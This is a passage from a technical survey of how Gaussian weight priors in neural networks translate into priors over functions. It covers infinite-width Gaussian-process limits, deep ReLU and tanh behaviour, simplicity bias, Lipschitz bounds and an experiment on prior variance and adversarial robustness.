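The weight density has no such peak. Its maximum, at the origin, is 1/(2π), or about 0.16. A slope of 0.01 is 2.7 times as probable as a slope of 1 if we compare the weight density at each slope's most probable weights, but 11 times as probable if we compare the density of the slope itself.

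The density of the slope also depends on the network's width. Gaunt's formulas cover the linear network with M hidden units, whose slope is a sum of M such products. For M = 2, the slope has density e^(−|β|)/2, which happens to be proportional to the weight density at the best weights for each slope. For M = 100, the slope is close to normal with standard deviation 10. Its density at a slope of 10 is then about 0.6 times its density at zero, although the weight density is 22,000 times lower at the best weights for a slope of 10 than at zero weights. All three networks compute the same functions, and the best weights for a given slope have the same length in all three. The slope densities differ because the width changes how much volume in weight space gives slopes near each value.

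### Exact densities for ReLU networks

Similar formulas now exist for deep ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and no offsets. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) and *Exact Marginal Prior Distributions of Finite Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) independently derive the exact density of the output at a single input.

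Each hidden unit is active, meaning that it passes on a positive number, with probability one half. Given which units are active, the network behaves at that input like a narrower linear network. The density is therefore a mixture over the possible numbers of active units in each layer. If a layer has no active units at all, nothing gets through and the output is exactly zero. With hidden layers of widths d₁, d₂, and so on, this happens with probability

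1 − (1 − 2^(−d₁)) (1 − 2^(−d₂)) …

In a network with one hidden layer of four units, the probability that all four are inactive at a given input, making the output zero, is 1/16. In a further quarter of draws, exactly one unit is active, and for standard normal weights and an input of length 1, the output then has the density K₀ from the two-weight network. A network without offsets scales with its input, so if its output is zero at x, it is zero at every positive multiple of x. Very small networks therefore put non-negligible probability on functions that are flat along whole directions. With 50 hidden units, the probability that all are inactive at a given input is below 10⁻¹⁵.

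*Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) shows that the rest of the distribution is a mixture of zero-mean normals with different variances. Its tails get heavier with depth, which also affects what a typical draw looks like.

These formulas describe one input at a time, but a claim about smoothness or robustness involves at least two. Two function priors can give the same output distribution at every input and still differ in how likely neighbouring inputs are to get similar outputs. Noci and colleagues leave the extension to multiple inputs to future work.

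### The most probable weights and the most probable function

Even if each function had exactly one weight setting, ranking the weights by density can still give a different order from ranking the functions by density. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, drawn from a standard normal, and computes a bump of height e^θ. The density of θ peaks at 0, where the height is 1, but the density of the height peaks at e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The peaks differ because a density measures probability per unit, and a unit of θ covers a shorter range of heights when θ is low than when it is high. Converting the density of θ to the density of the height therefore requires dividing by the derivative of the height with respect to θ.

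In 1993, Wolpert, in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, applied this rule to neural networks. He treated a function as the list of its outputs at a finite set of inputs, and showed that

log p(f | D) = log p(w | D) − log J(w) + constant

where J(w) is the factor by which the map from weights to functions expands volume near w. Ordinary training with weight decay maximises the first term alone. Finding the most probable function requires the correction term −log J(w) as well. The formula assumes that every function has the same number of equivalent settings and that these all have the same density. Permutations satisfy this under a Gaussian prior, but ReLU rescaling doesn't. In a linear model J is constant, so the correction has no effect, which fits with the exact translation available there.

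Wolpert's simplest example shows that the correction can reverse a ranking. The network has a single tanh output, and each input switches on just one weight, so the output for input i is tanh(wᵢ). If each weight is standard normal, its most probable value is 0, so the most probable weights give the constant function zero. But the density of each output has a local minimum at zero. It peaks near ±0.96, where it is almost twice as high, because tanh squeezes a wide range of large weights into a narrow range of outputs. The most probable function therefore has outputs close to the extremes.

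With hidden units, the correction favours functions whose weights can change a lot without affecting the outputs. Wolpert welcomed this as a justification for pruning, since such functions take few bits to describe. But if a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function, so J(w) is zero and the density of the function is infinite. The same happens when two hidden units have identical incoming weights. Unless the weight prior falls to zero fast enough near such weights, these functions have the highest posterior density whatever the data are.

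None of this affects a prediction that averages over the posterior. The average of f(x; w) over the weights equals the average of f(x) over functions, with no correction, because an integral takes volume into account. Wolpert points out that one cannot absorb the correction into the prior, since a new prior that made the two maxima agree would change the averages.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the coordinates

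*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule to make a stronger objection to MAP estimates. For any weight setting w₀, the model can be described by new parameters w′ = (w − w₀)³, with each entry cubed. Every set of functions keeps the same prior probability, but the density of w′ is infinite where w = w₀, so the MAP estimate is w₀ regardless of the data.

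They also give a milder example involving smoothness. They fit a weighted sum of bumps to noisy data, with a standard normal prior on the weights, then repeated the fit with each weight replaced by its reciprocal. The original MAP estimate favoured small weights. In the new coordinates, the density no longer peaked at zero weight, and the fit used more bumps and was less smooth. The function prior was identical in both fits, so the preference for smooth functions had come from the coordinates.

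The obvious remedy is to maximise the density over functions instead. Qiu and colleagues generalise Wolpert's correction to

log p(D | w) + log p(w) − ½ log det E[J(x)ᵀ J(x)]

where J(x) now contains the derivatives of the output at x with respect to each weight, and E averages over some distribution of inputs. Changing coordinates no longer changes the answer. The modeller has to choose the distribution of inputs, though, and the most probable function depends on that choice. For an image classifier it could be a distribution over natural images, so that what the network does on random noise wouldn't count. Even a density on functions, then, ranks them only relative to a way of measuring distances between them. The probability of a set of functions needs no such choice.

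The new objective is well behaved only if the determinant is never zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every combination of small weight changes alters the function at one or more of the chosen inputs. Almost every neural network violates this condition. If two hidden units have the same weights, raising an incoming weight of one and lowering the matching weight of the other by the same small amount cancels out, so the determinant is zero and the objective is infinite. They show that any symmetry like swapping these two units causes the same problem at the weight settings it leaves unchanged. ReLU rescaling makes the determinant zero everywhere, so it does not single out any particular function. They handle it by counting only the nonzero eigenvalues. By Wolpert's argument about outgoing weights, the constant function has infinite density, but so do a great many others.

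Qiu and colleagues first tested the idea on a regression problem that meets the condition, using a sum of sines and cosines with coefficients tanh(wᵢ). They generated the data from the model's own prior, with a noise level of 0.1. The function-space MAP estimate had lower test error than the ordinary MAP estimate over a wide range of sample sizes. Its training error stayed near 0.1, whereas the ordinary estimate fitted the noise almost perfectly when data were scarce. But the advantage depended on the set-up. Test error rose when they took the evaluation inputs from only the middle tenth of the range. When they assumed ten times the true noise level, the function-space estimate underfitted badly, while the ordinary one changed relatively little.

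For real networks, Qiu and colleagues added a small constant to the matrix to remove the infinities, then approximated the determinant with a penalty that takes less compute and measures how much the outputs change when the weights are slightly and randomly perturbed. This lowered the error on seven of eight small regression datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a network pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.4%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the small size of these gains to the lack of a well-motivated prior. The penalty also discourages sensitivity to changes in the weights, which isn't the same as sensitivity to changes in the input.

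They also question how much the coordinates matter in practice, since nobody re-parametrises a network halfway through training and people have developed their architectures and training methods with the standard weights in mind. This is reasonable, and a theorem supports it for some networks.

### What the smallest weights measure

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, consider ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and as many hidden units as needed. They ask how small ½‖w‖² can be for a network that computes a given function f, leaving the offsets out of the count. The answer is

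R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total amount by which the slope of f changes along the line. A triangular bump of height 1 and base 2 has slope changes of 1, −2 and 1, so its integral is 4. Making the bump ten times narrower raises the integral to 40. The other term matters for functions that are nearly straight. For a line of slope β it equals 2|β|, because representing the line takes two ReLU units facing in opposite directions.

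The rescaling symmetry explains the formula. A hidden unit with weights u and v bends the function at one point, changing its slope by |uv|. The smallest value of ½(u² + v²) among the unit's rescalings is also |uv|, as in the linear network. Summing these minimum values over the units gives the total change in slope.

Minimising the training loss plus ‖w‖²/(2s²) is therefore the same as minimising the loss plus R(f)/s², if the network has enough units and the optimiser finds the best solution. Here weight decay does penalise a property of the function, and that property is related to smoothness. Weight decay also limits the Lipschitz constant, because the slope at any input is a sum of products uⱼvⱼ over the active units and can't exceed ½‖w‖². Small weights therefore guarantee a gentle function, though a function with large weights can be gentle too.

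Savarese and colleagues prove that, among functions that pass through every data point, joining neighbouring points with straight lines always gives the lowest possible R(f). Other functions usually reach the same minimum, because R(f) depends on how much the slope changes in total and not on how suddenly it changes. When they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but with different functions.

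This is the best argument for reading a weight prior as a preference over functions. But it concerns the lowest-penalty weights for each function, and a draw from the prior is nothing like the lowest-penalty weights for a simple function. Consider such a network with 1,000 hidden units and an isotropic Gaussian prior. For a random draw, R(f) is the sum of the 1,000 products |uⱼvⱼ|, about 637s², so the penalty R(f)/s² is about 637 whatever the value of s. The penalty for a constant function is zero, so MAP estimation favours it over a typical draw by a factor of e⁶³⁷ before any data arrive. Yet the prior practically never produces a function with a penalty below 500. Weight decay and a Bayesian neural network with the same Gaussian prior can therefore favour very different functions.

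Savarese and colleagues also note that penalising the offsets, as a fully isotropic prior does, would substantially change the theorem's result. They conjectured a formula for functions of several inputs, based on the matrix of second derivatives. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) studies this case, including which functions can be represented with a finite weight norm.

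For deeper networks, *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) likewise defines the penalty on a function as the one that weight decay induces, but no formula as simple as total curvature seems to be known. A chain of D weights with no nonlinearity gives some idea of how depth changes the penalty. The smallest value of ½‖w‖² for a slope β is (D/2)|β|^(2/D). Slopes of 0.01 and 100 therefore have penalties of 0.01 and 100 with two weights, but 0.2 and 20 with four, so the same weight decay penalizes gentle slopes more and steep ones much less.

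## What functions a random network computes

The probability of a set of functions is the integral of the prior over the weights that produce those functions, and for most networks we can't compute this integral. In very wide networks, however, the function prior becomes a Gaussian process with a kernel we can calculate, from which we can work out what a typical draw looks like.

### Neal's limit

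Under the isotropic Gaussian prior, each hidden unit adds the same variance to the output of the one-hidden-layer network, so the output variance grows with the number of hidden units M. Neal's solution was to give each output weight a variance of σ_w²/M. The output is then a sum of M independent terms with the same distribution, plus the offset b, and its variance no longer depends on M. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as M grows, so the function prior becomes a GP. Its kernel is

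k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(a + u·x) h(a + u·x′)]

where σ_b² is the variance of b, and E averages over the incoming weights u and offset a of a single hidden unit.

With few hidden units, each draw of the weights has its own features and therefore its own kernel, but with infinitely many, all draws share one kernel because each contains every possible feature in the same proportions. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (Bracale, Favaro and colleagues, 2021) proves that the infinite-width limit holds for whole functions as well as for finite sets of outputs, and that the limiting functions are continuous.

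A prior that gives every weight a fixed variance s² corresponds to σ_w² = Ms². Widening a network without changing s therefore raises σ_w².

### One layer at a time

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended Neal's result to networks with many hidden layers. The kernel of the first layer's weighted sums is

K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d

where d is the number of inputs. Each hidden layer then converts one kernel into the next:

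K_t(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(z) h(z′)]

Here z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K_{t−1}(x, x) and K_{t−1}(x′, x′), and covariance K_{t−1}(x, x′). After the last hidden layer, K_t is the kernel of the network's output.

The modeller can choose only the nonlinearity h, the number of layers and the two variances. Alberts and Bilionis point out that getting a particular Gaussian process this way requires finding a nonlinearity that produces its kernel, and that no general procedure for finding one exists.

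The same recursion appears in work on how signals travel through random networks, as *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) discusses. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer and found that they closely matched the recursion. The limiting GP also predicts reasonably well. Lee and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and their best ReLU GP reached 55.7% test accuracy, against 53.1% for their best fully connected ReLU network. Both are far below the 92% a small convolutional network reaches on CIFAR-10.

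### ReLU networks flatten with depth

For the ReLU, the average in the recursion has an exact formula. Without offsets (σ_b = 0), each layer multiplies the variance of the output by σ_w²/2 and changes the correlation c between the outputs for two inputs to

[√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c] / π

The weight variance does not appear in this expression. For two orthogonal inputs, the first hidden layer increases c from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. The correlation rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden values for any two inputs partly agree even when the inputs are orthogonal.

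The table shows results for two orthogonal inputs as network depth increases. The last column, 1 − arccos(c)/π, is the probability that the two outputs have the same sign, in which case a binary classifier gives both inputs the same label.

| Hidden layers | Correlation of outputs | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 84% |
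| 50 | 0.99 | 95% |

Even inputs that point in opposite directions (c = −1) have c = 0 after one hidden layer, so any two inputs have at least a 95% chance of getting the same label after 51 hidden layers. Adding offsets doesn't prevent this, because Lee and colleagues note that the correlation in ReLU networks tends to 1 whatever the variances of the weights and offsets are.

Depth flattens the function a random network computes, but it also makes the remaining variation more jagged. With one hidden layer, moving the input by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) typically changes the output 8% as much as moving to an orthogonal input does. With 50 hidden layers, it changes the output 42% as much. A deep random network therefore typically computes a large constant plus a small, jagged variation.

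In a ReLU network without biases, lowering the weight variance has no effect on the labels, whatever the width. Halving every weight in a network with L layers of weights divides the output by 2^L without changing its sign. An isotropic Gaussian prior with s = 0.01 therefore gives the same distribution over binary classifiers as one with s = 100.

### Order and chaos in tanh networks

The variances matter more when h is tanh, because tanh flattens out for large inputs. Poole and colleagues found that the average square q of the numbers entering each layer settles at the same value q* for every input, often within four layers. The correlation between two inputs takes longer to settle, typically about 20 layers.

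What happens to nearby inputs depends on

χ = σ_w² E[h′(√q* z)²]

where z is standard normal. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by χ, on average. If χ is below 1, nearby inputs move closer together at every layer, and the network is in what researchers call the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, they move apart, and the network is in the chaotic phase. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains the two phases as a competition between offsets and weights. Every input receives the same random offsets, which make the hidden values more alike, while large random weights amplify the differences.

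*Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (Singh and Singh, 2026) calculates that a tanh network with σ_b² = 0.05 crosses from order to chaos at σ_w² = 1.761. The other two rows of this table come from evaluating the formula for χ numerically.

| σ_w² | χ | Size of a small difference after 20 layers, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
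| 1.76 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 19 |

Doubling the standard deviation of every weight, from the first row to the last, raises the 20-layer network's sensitivity about 300-fold. In the linear model, doubling s only doubled the slope.

Tran and colleagues plot draws from tanh networks with standard normal offsets and standard normal weights divided by the square root of the width (σ_w² = σ_b² = 1). The draws flatten into horizontal lines as the depth increases from two layers to four and then eight. This happens because the slope of tanh is never more than 1, so χ is always below σ_w², and any tanh network with σ_w² of 1 or less is in the ordered phase. For these settings χ is about 0.40, so eight layers would shrink a small difference between inputs to about 2.5% of its original size.

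In very deep networks, both phases produce useless functions. According to the summary of the theory in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020), draws in the ordered phase become constant in most cases, and draws in the chaotic phase become discontinuous almost everywhere. Draws exactly on the boundary between the phases degenerate as they do in the ordered phase, but more slowly.

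Networks still train best at the boundary. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) calculates how many layers the correlation takes to approach its final value. In the ordered phase, the remaining difference shrinks by a factor of e every −1/ln χ layers, which is 3.6 layers for χ = 0.76 and grows without bound as χ approaches 1. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks were trainable only if they were not much deeper than this scale. Lee and colleagues found that their GPs also predicted best close to the boundary.

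But setting χ to 1 controls only the slope. Singh and Singh study networks with a single input and show that, for smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, the variance of the second derivative then grows in proportion to depth, and that of the third in proportion to depth squared. Making the network four times deeper leaves its typical slope unchanged but doubles its typical second derivative, so its slope stays roughly constant over only about half the distance. They also prove that the variance of every derivative stays bounded if each layer instead adds a correction to its input, scaled by one over the square root of the number of layers.

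### One setting for every input

The recursion shows why adjusting the weight variance can't make the score flat around realistic inputs and steep between classes. As long as all the weights in a layer share one variance, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, not on whether they are photographs or noise. This is still true when each layer has its own variance.

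Suppose an adversary can rotate the input by 0.02 radians, and the nearest image of another class is 0.14 radians away. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the label changes over the smaller distance in 0.6% of draws from the prior and over the larger distance in 4.4%. With 50 hidden layers, the figures are 0.6% and 2.5%, so the two rates are closer together. Changing the weight variance doesn't affect any of these figures. With a squared-exponential Gaussian process, the modeller could shorten the lengthscale to make label changes over the larger distance much more common.

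In a tanh network, the weight variance raises or lowers together the probability that a tiny perturbation changes the label and the probability that a move to an input from another class does. When the network is deep and the variance is low, the label hardly ever changes in either case. When the network is deep and the variance is high, any two different inputs end up with the same correlation, so a tiny perturbation is as likely to change the label as a move to another class.

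### Looking at draws from the prior

These calculations assume infinite width and fully connected layers. For other networks, we can draw weights from the prior and look at the predictions before any training, which is called a prior predictive check. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) does this for ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, with a standard normal prior on every weight. For each draw, it averages the predicted class probabilities over the CIFAR-10 training images.

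In each draw shown, the network gave high probability to the same few classes for all the images. When the predictions were also averaged over 100 draws, the ten classes were almost equally probable. Only the first result is informative, because the prior treats the ten classes identically, so an average over enough draws has to be uniform whether or not any single draw distinguishes a truck from a frog.

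Wenzel and colleagues repeated the check with He scaling, which divides the weight variance by the number of inputs to each unit, and got similar results. They also tried different variances for the normal prior, but a sharpened posterior still predicted better than the exact one (the cold posterior effect).

Tran and colleagues reproduced the result on MNIST with LeNet-5, a much smaller convolutional network. Each of the three draws they examined strongly favoured a single digit across the whole training set, while the average of 200 draws was fairly uniform. Choosing each layer's variance at random for each draw made no difference. They report that the problem disappears under priors fitted to a GP.

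High correlations between outputs are enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose each class score has standard deviation σ, and a class's scores for any two images have correlation 0.99. Each score is then the sum of a part common to all images and an image-specific part with standard deviation 0.1σ. Among ten classes, the largest common part exceeds the second largest by about 0.54σ on average. The image-specific parts typically shift the difference between two classes by only 0.14σ, so in most draws the same class scores highest on nearly every image. Lowering σ makes the class probabilities more even but doesn't change which class scores highest.

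For the same reason, passing this check means little. A network that ignored its input and gave every image a 10% probability for each digit would pass perfectly. A better check would also measure how much the predictions differ between images.

### The case for a prior on simple functions

Some researchers see the same concentration as a strength. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse, Louis and others have argued in a series of papers that random networks strongly favour simple functions, and that this is a large part of why trained networks generalise. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, studies the prior on Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit. The thesis finds that the probability of a function f is at most roughly

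P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

where K(f) is the complexity of f, in the sense of how many bits it takes to describe, and a is a constant that depends on the network. With a = 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the bound.

A coding argument gives some reason to expect this. We can give each function a code word of about log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the function's probability, so that probable functions get short words. Anyone who knows the architecture and the prior can decode these words, so if both are easy to describe, every probable function has a short description. The argument is exact only when the weights take finitely many values. It implies that complex functions are improbable, but not that simple functions are probable.

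Such a bias would help networks generalise because many different functions fit the training data. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions. If we know the correct output for 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, and most of them do no better than guessing on the rest. A prior that favours simple functions picks out the few that continue a pattern. Mingard also argues that, for wide networks, ordinary stochastic training approximates Bayesian inference. If so, this prior matters even for people who never compute a posterior.

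This view is compatible with the prior predictive checks. A constant function is about the simplest there is, so a prior that favours simple functions should often produce nearly constant draws. If the training set contains two classes and the labels are reliable, the data rule out every constant function, and Bayes' rule doesn't change the relative probabilities of the functions that still fit. A prior with 99% of its probability on constant functions then gives the same posterior as one with none, provided both assign the same relative probabilities to all other functions. The checks show that typical draws are poor classifiers, but not that the posterior will be poor.

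The GP results of Lee and colleagues support this to some extent. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, their best tanh GP had 50 layers and reached 37.0% accuracy, compared with 33.8% for the best trained tanh network. But they found that accuracy eventually falls to chance as depth increases, because the input-dependent part of the kernel becomes too small for the computer's numerical precision.

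### Simple, smooth and robust

Random networks could favour simple functions without favouring smooth or robust ones. For example, parity, which returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short description, but it is as unstable as a function can be because flipping any bit of any input changes the output. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post on alignment theory, uses parity to argue that program length can't be the right notion of simplicity for neural networks, since parity is hard for them to learn.

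The kernel shows why parity is improbable. In a wide ReLU network with two hidden layers, no offsets and seven inputs, each +1 or −1, flipping one input changes the sign of the output in about 21% of draws. Parity requires the sign to change for all 448 pairs of input vectors that differ in one entry. The prior favours functions that give similar inputs similar outputs. Many of these functions are simple, but parity, though also simple, is not one of them.

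A function can also be smooth and robust without being simple. If 1,000 points are all at least one unit apart and we label them at random, any description of the labels needs about 1,000 bits. The distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues would still label every point correctly, even after any perturbation shorter than half a unit.

Tsipras and colleagues describe a classifier that averages 10,000 weak features. It is simple, since it can be written in one line, and smooth, since it is linear with a gentle slope. A preference for simple or smooth functions would favour this classifier, even though it is almost always wrong under attack.

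Measuring simplicity on Boolean functions makes it hard to see the difference between robustness to random changes and robustness to adversarial ones. A function that copies the first bit of a seven-bit input has a very short description, and flipping a random bit changes its output only one time in seven. But an adversary who can choose the bit can change the output every time, so in the worst case the function is no more robust than parity.

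The distinction also matters for predicting what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives the example of an agent trained on a game in which a coin always lies at the end of the level. The training data fit both "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level", so the prior determines which rule the agent follows once the coin moves. The post proposes replacing program length with a ranking of functions derived from a kernel (the one governing training in very wide networks, not Neal's). In its one-dimensional example, most of these functions are sine waves. According to the post, it is hard to use sine waves to express a question such as whether a network is deceptive.

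### Weight variance and the preference for simplicity

Mingard finds that the weight variance controls how strongly the prior favours simple functions. The strength of this preference, a, is 1 in the ordered phase. Raising the variance moves the network into the chaotic phase, where a is below 1 and the network generalises poorly.

Even a small drop in a matters because there are so many complex functions. About 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. When a = 1, each has probability 2^(−K), so every level of complexity receives about the same total probability. If a falls to 0.8, the total at level K is proportional to 2^(0.2K), and functions of 100 bits are together about 65,000 times as probable as functions of 20 bits. In the limit of infinite depth, a chaotic tanh network has a uniform prior over Boolean functions, so training examples provide no information about the function's values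 on unseen inputs.

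## How weight variance affects Lipschitz constants and measured robustness

Lowering the variance of a weight prior lowers an upper bound on how steep the network can be. The bound is easy to calculate and is the main reason to hope that a tighter prior gives a more robust classifier.

### One factor for each layer

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds offsets and applies the nonlinearity h. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector (its largest singular value). Two inputs to the layer that are a distance r apart are therefore at most ‖W‖r apart after the multiplication. The offsets are the same for both inputs and cancel, and ReLU and tanh never change faster than their input, so neither can increase the distance. Applying this to K layers in turn gives

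L ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ … ‖W_K‖

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) traces this bound to Szegedy and colleagues. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* extends the bound to convolutional layers, which are also linear maps.

For a Gaussian prior, random matrix theory gives the size of each factor. If an m-by-n matrix has independent normal entries with mean zero and standard deviation a, its expected spectral norm is at most a(√m + √n). The probability that the norm exceeds this bound by more than 4a is below 0.1%, by a concentration result in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010).

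*The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Blaas and Roberts, 2021) reports the main experiment on weight variance and robustness. The network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 ReLU units, and 10 outputs. The table applies the formula to each layer. The last column shows the root-mean-square factor by which a layer, including its ReLU, stretches a small move in a fixed direction.

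| Layer | Largest stretch, a(√m + √n) | Typical stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 784 → 32 | 33.7a | 4.0a |
| 32 → 64 | 13.7a | 5.7a |
| 64 → 32 | 13.7a | 4.0a |
| 32 → 10 | 8.8a | 3.2a |
| Product | about 55,000a⁴ | about 290a⁴ |

Since a⁴ is the square of the variance, the bound is 55,000 at variance 1, 550 at variance 0.1 and 5.5 at variance 0.01.

### How loose the bound is

The two products in the table differ by a factor of about 190. The larger one assumes that the difference between two inputs always points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux explain that each nonlinearity would then have to turn one layer's most-stretched output direction into the next layer's most-stretched input direction, which it can do only to a limited extent. In an idealised case where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, they find that each nonlinearity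 reduces the achievable slope by a factor of about π, or about 100 in total for five layers.

The bound also ignores that ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but notes that it does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU and tanh lie between 0 and 1. The bound would be the same if every ReLU were replaced by the absolute value, which makes negative inputs positive instead of setting them to zero.

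The gap grows very large in deep networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that for ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they could find at ImageNet images. In a small example with two inputs, where they could sample the whole input region densely, the steepest slope was 144 and the bound was 389. The steepest slope at the training points alone was 136, much closer to 144 than the bound was.

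Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues proved in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) that the true Lipschitz constant of a random ReLU network with one hidden layer is of order √d, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the network's width. Their hidden weights have variance 2/N, where N is the width, and their output weights have variance 1. With these variances, the product bound grows like √N, so it gets looser as the network gets wider.

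*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) extended this to deep networks without offsets. With L hidden layers, the true constant is of order √(d ln(eL)). Going from one hidden layer to ten raises it by a factor of 1.8, while the nine extra matrices raise the product bound by a factor of nearly 12,000. The matching upper and lower bounds require a width of order dL⁶ ln(eL), which is billions of units for 784 inputs and ten layers, so they describe a wide-network limit rather than any practical network. With offsets, the upper bound grows like √L instead.

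Dirksen and colleagues also consider attackers who can change every input coordinate by up to ε. The relevant Lipschitz constant is then of order d instead of √d, which makes it 28 times larger for 784 pixels.

None of these corrections changes how the constant depends on a. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the true Lipschitz constant by exactly c^K and does not change the predicted labels. The prior variance therefore controls the steepness of random draws, even though the product bound badly overestimates that steepness. But because rescaling leaves the labels unchanged, a lower variance can improve robustness in such a network only by changing what the network learns from data.

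### The experiment

Blaas and Roberts trained their network on 5,000 images from MNIST and, separately, on 5,000 from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put an isotropic Gaussian prior on all weights and biases, with a variance of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10.

They approximated the posterior by mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Gradient descent adjusts the means and variances to fit the data, with a penalty for divergence from the prior. To make predictions, they averaged the class probabilities of 100 networks drawn from the fitted distribution.

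Blaas and Roberts then attacked 1,000 test images, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks took 20 steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. Two versions used the average gradient over sampled networks, and another attacked the network at the posterior mean. They report results for whichever attack was strongest.

They estimated each Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of test images, taking the scores before conversion to probabilities as the outputs. The table gives their results for Euclidean distance, averaged over five random seeds. "Unchanged" is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not that class was correct.

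| Data | Prior variance | Lipschitz estimate, prior | Lipschitz estimate, posterior | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Unchanged | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 10.0% | 100% | 2.3 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 94.5% | 23.6% | 28.3% | 3.6 |
| MNIST | 1 | 126.2 | 7.6 | 94.8% | 30.9% | 35.7% | 6.6 |
| MNIST | 10 | 13,416.7 | 32.6 | 93.3% | 20.5% | 25.4% | 18.5 |
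| FashionMNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 100% | 2.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.0% | 6.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 203.3 | 12.7 | 82.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 19.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 20,818.4 | 32.3 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 18.2% | 17.5 |

At variance 0.01, the model is a constant classifier. It gives every class a probability of about 10%, so its loss is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), and no attack changes its answer. On FashionMNIST, its 8.8% accuracy under attack matches or beats that of every model that learned something. Choosing a variance by accuracy under attack alone could therefore select the constant classifier, and choosing by loss under attack would select it on both datasets.

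Above 0.01, lowering the variance always lowers the posterior Lipschitz estimate, but it does not make the classifier more robust. On MNIST, accuracy under attack is highest at variance 1, although the posterior estimate there is twice as large as at 0.1. On FashionMNIST, the share of unchanged predictions rises slightly with the variance, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Blaas and Roberts report no spread across seeds, so the FashionMNIST differences, only about one percentage point each on 1,000 images, may be noise. This is less likely for the MNIST differences, which are 7 to 10 points.

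Even the best of these figures is low. Changing the prior variance moved them by only about ten points, whereas Yang and colleagues used TRADES to reach about 97% accuracy on MNIST under attacks of the same size. The comparison is rough because they used a different kind of network and the full training set.

*Attacking Bayes* (2024) describes this experiment as a trade-off in which small prior variances give better robustness but cannot fit the data, while large ones fit the data but are less robust. The table supports this only for the increase in variance from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1 the network fits 99.7% of its MNIST training images, and raising the variance to 1 improves accuracy both with and without an attack.

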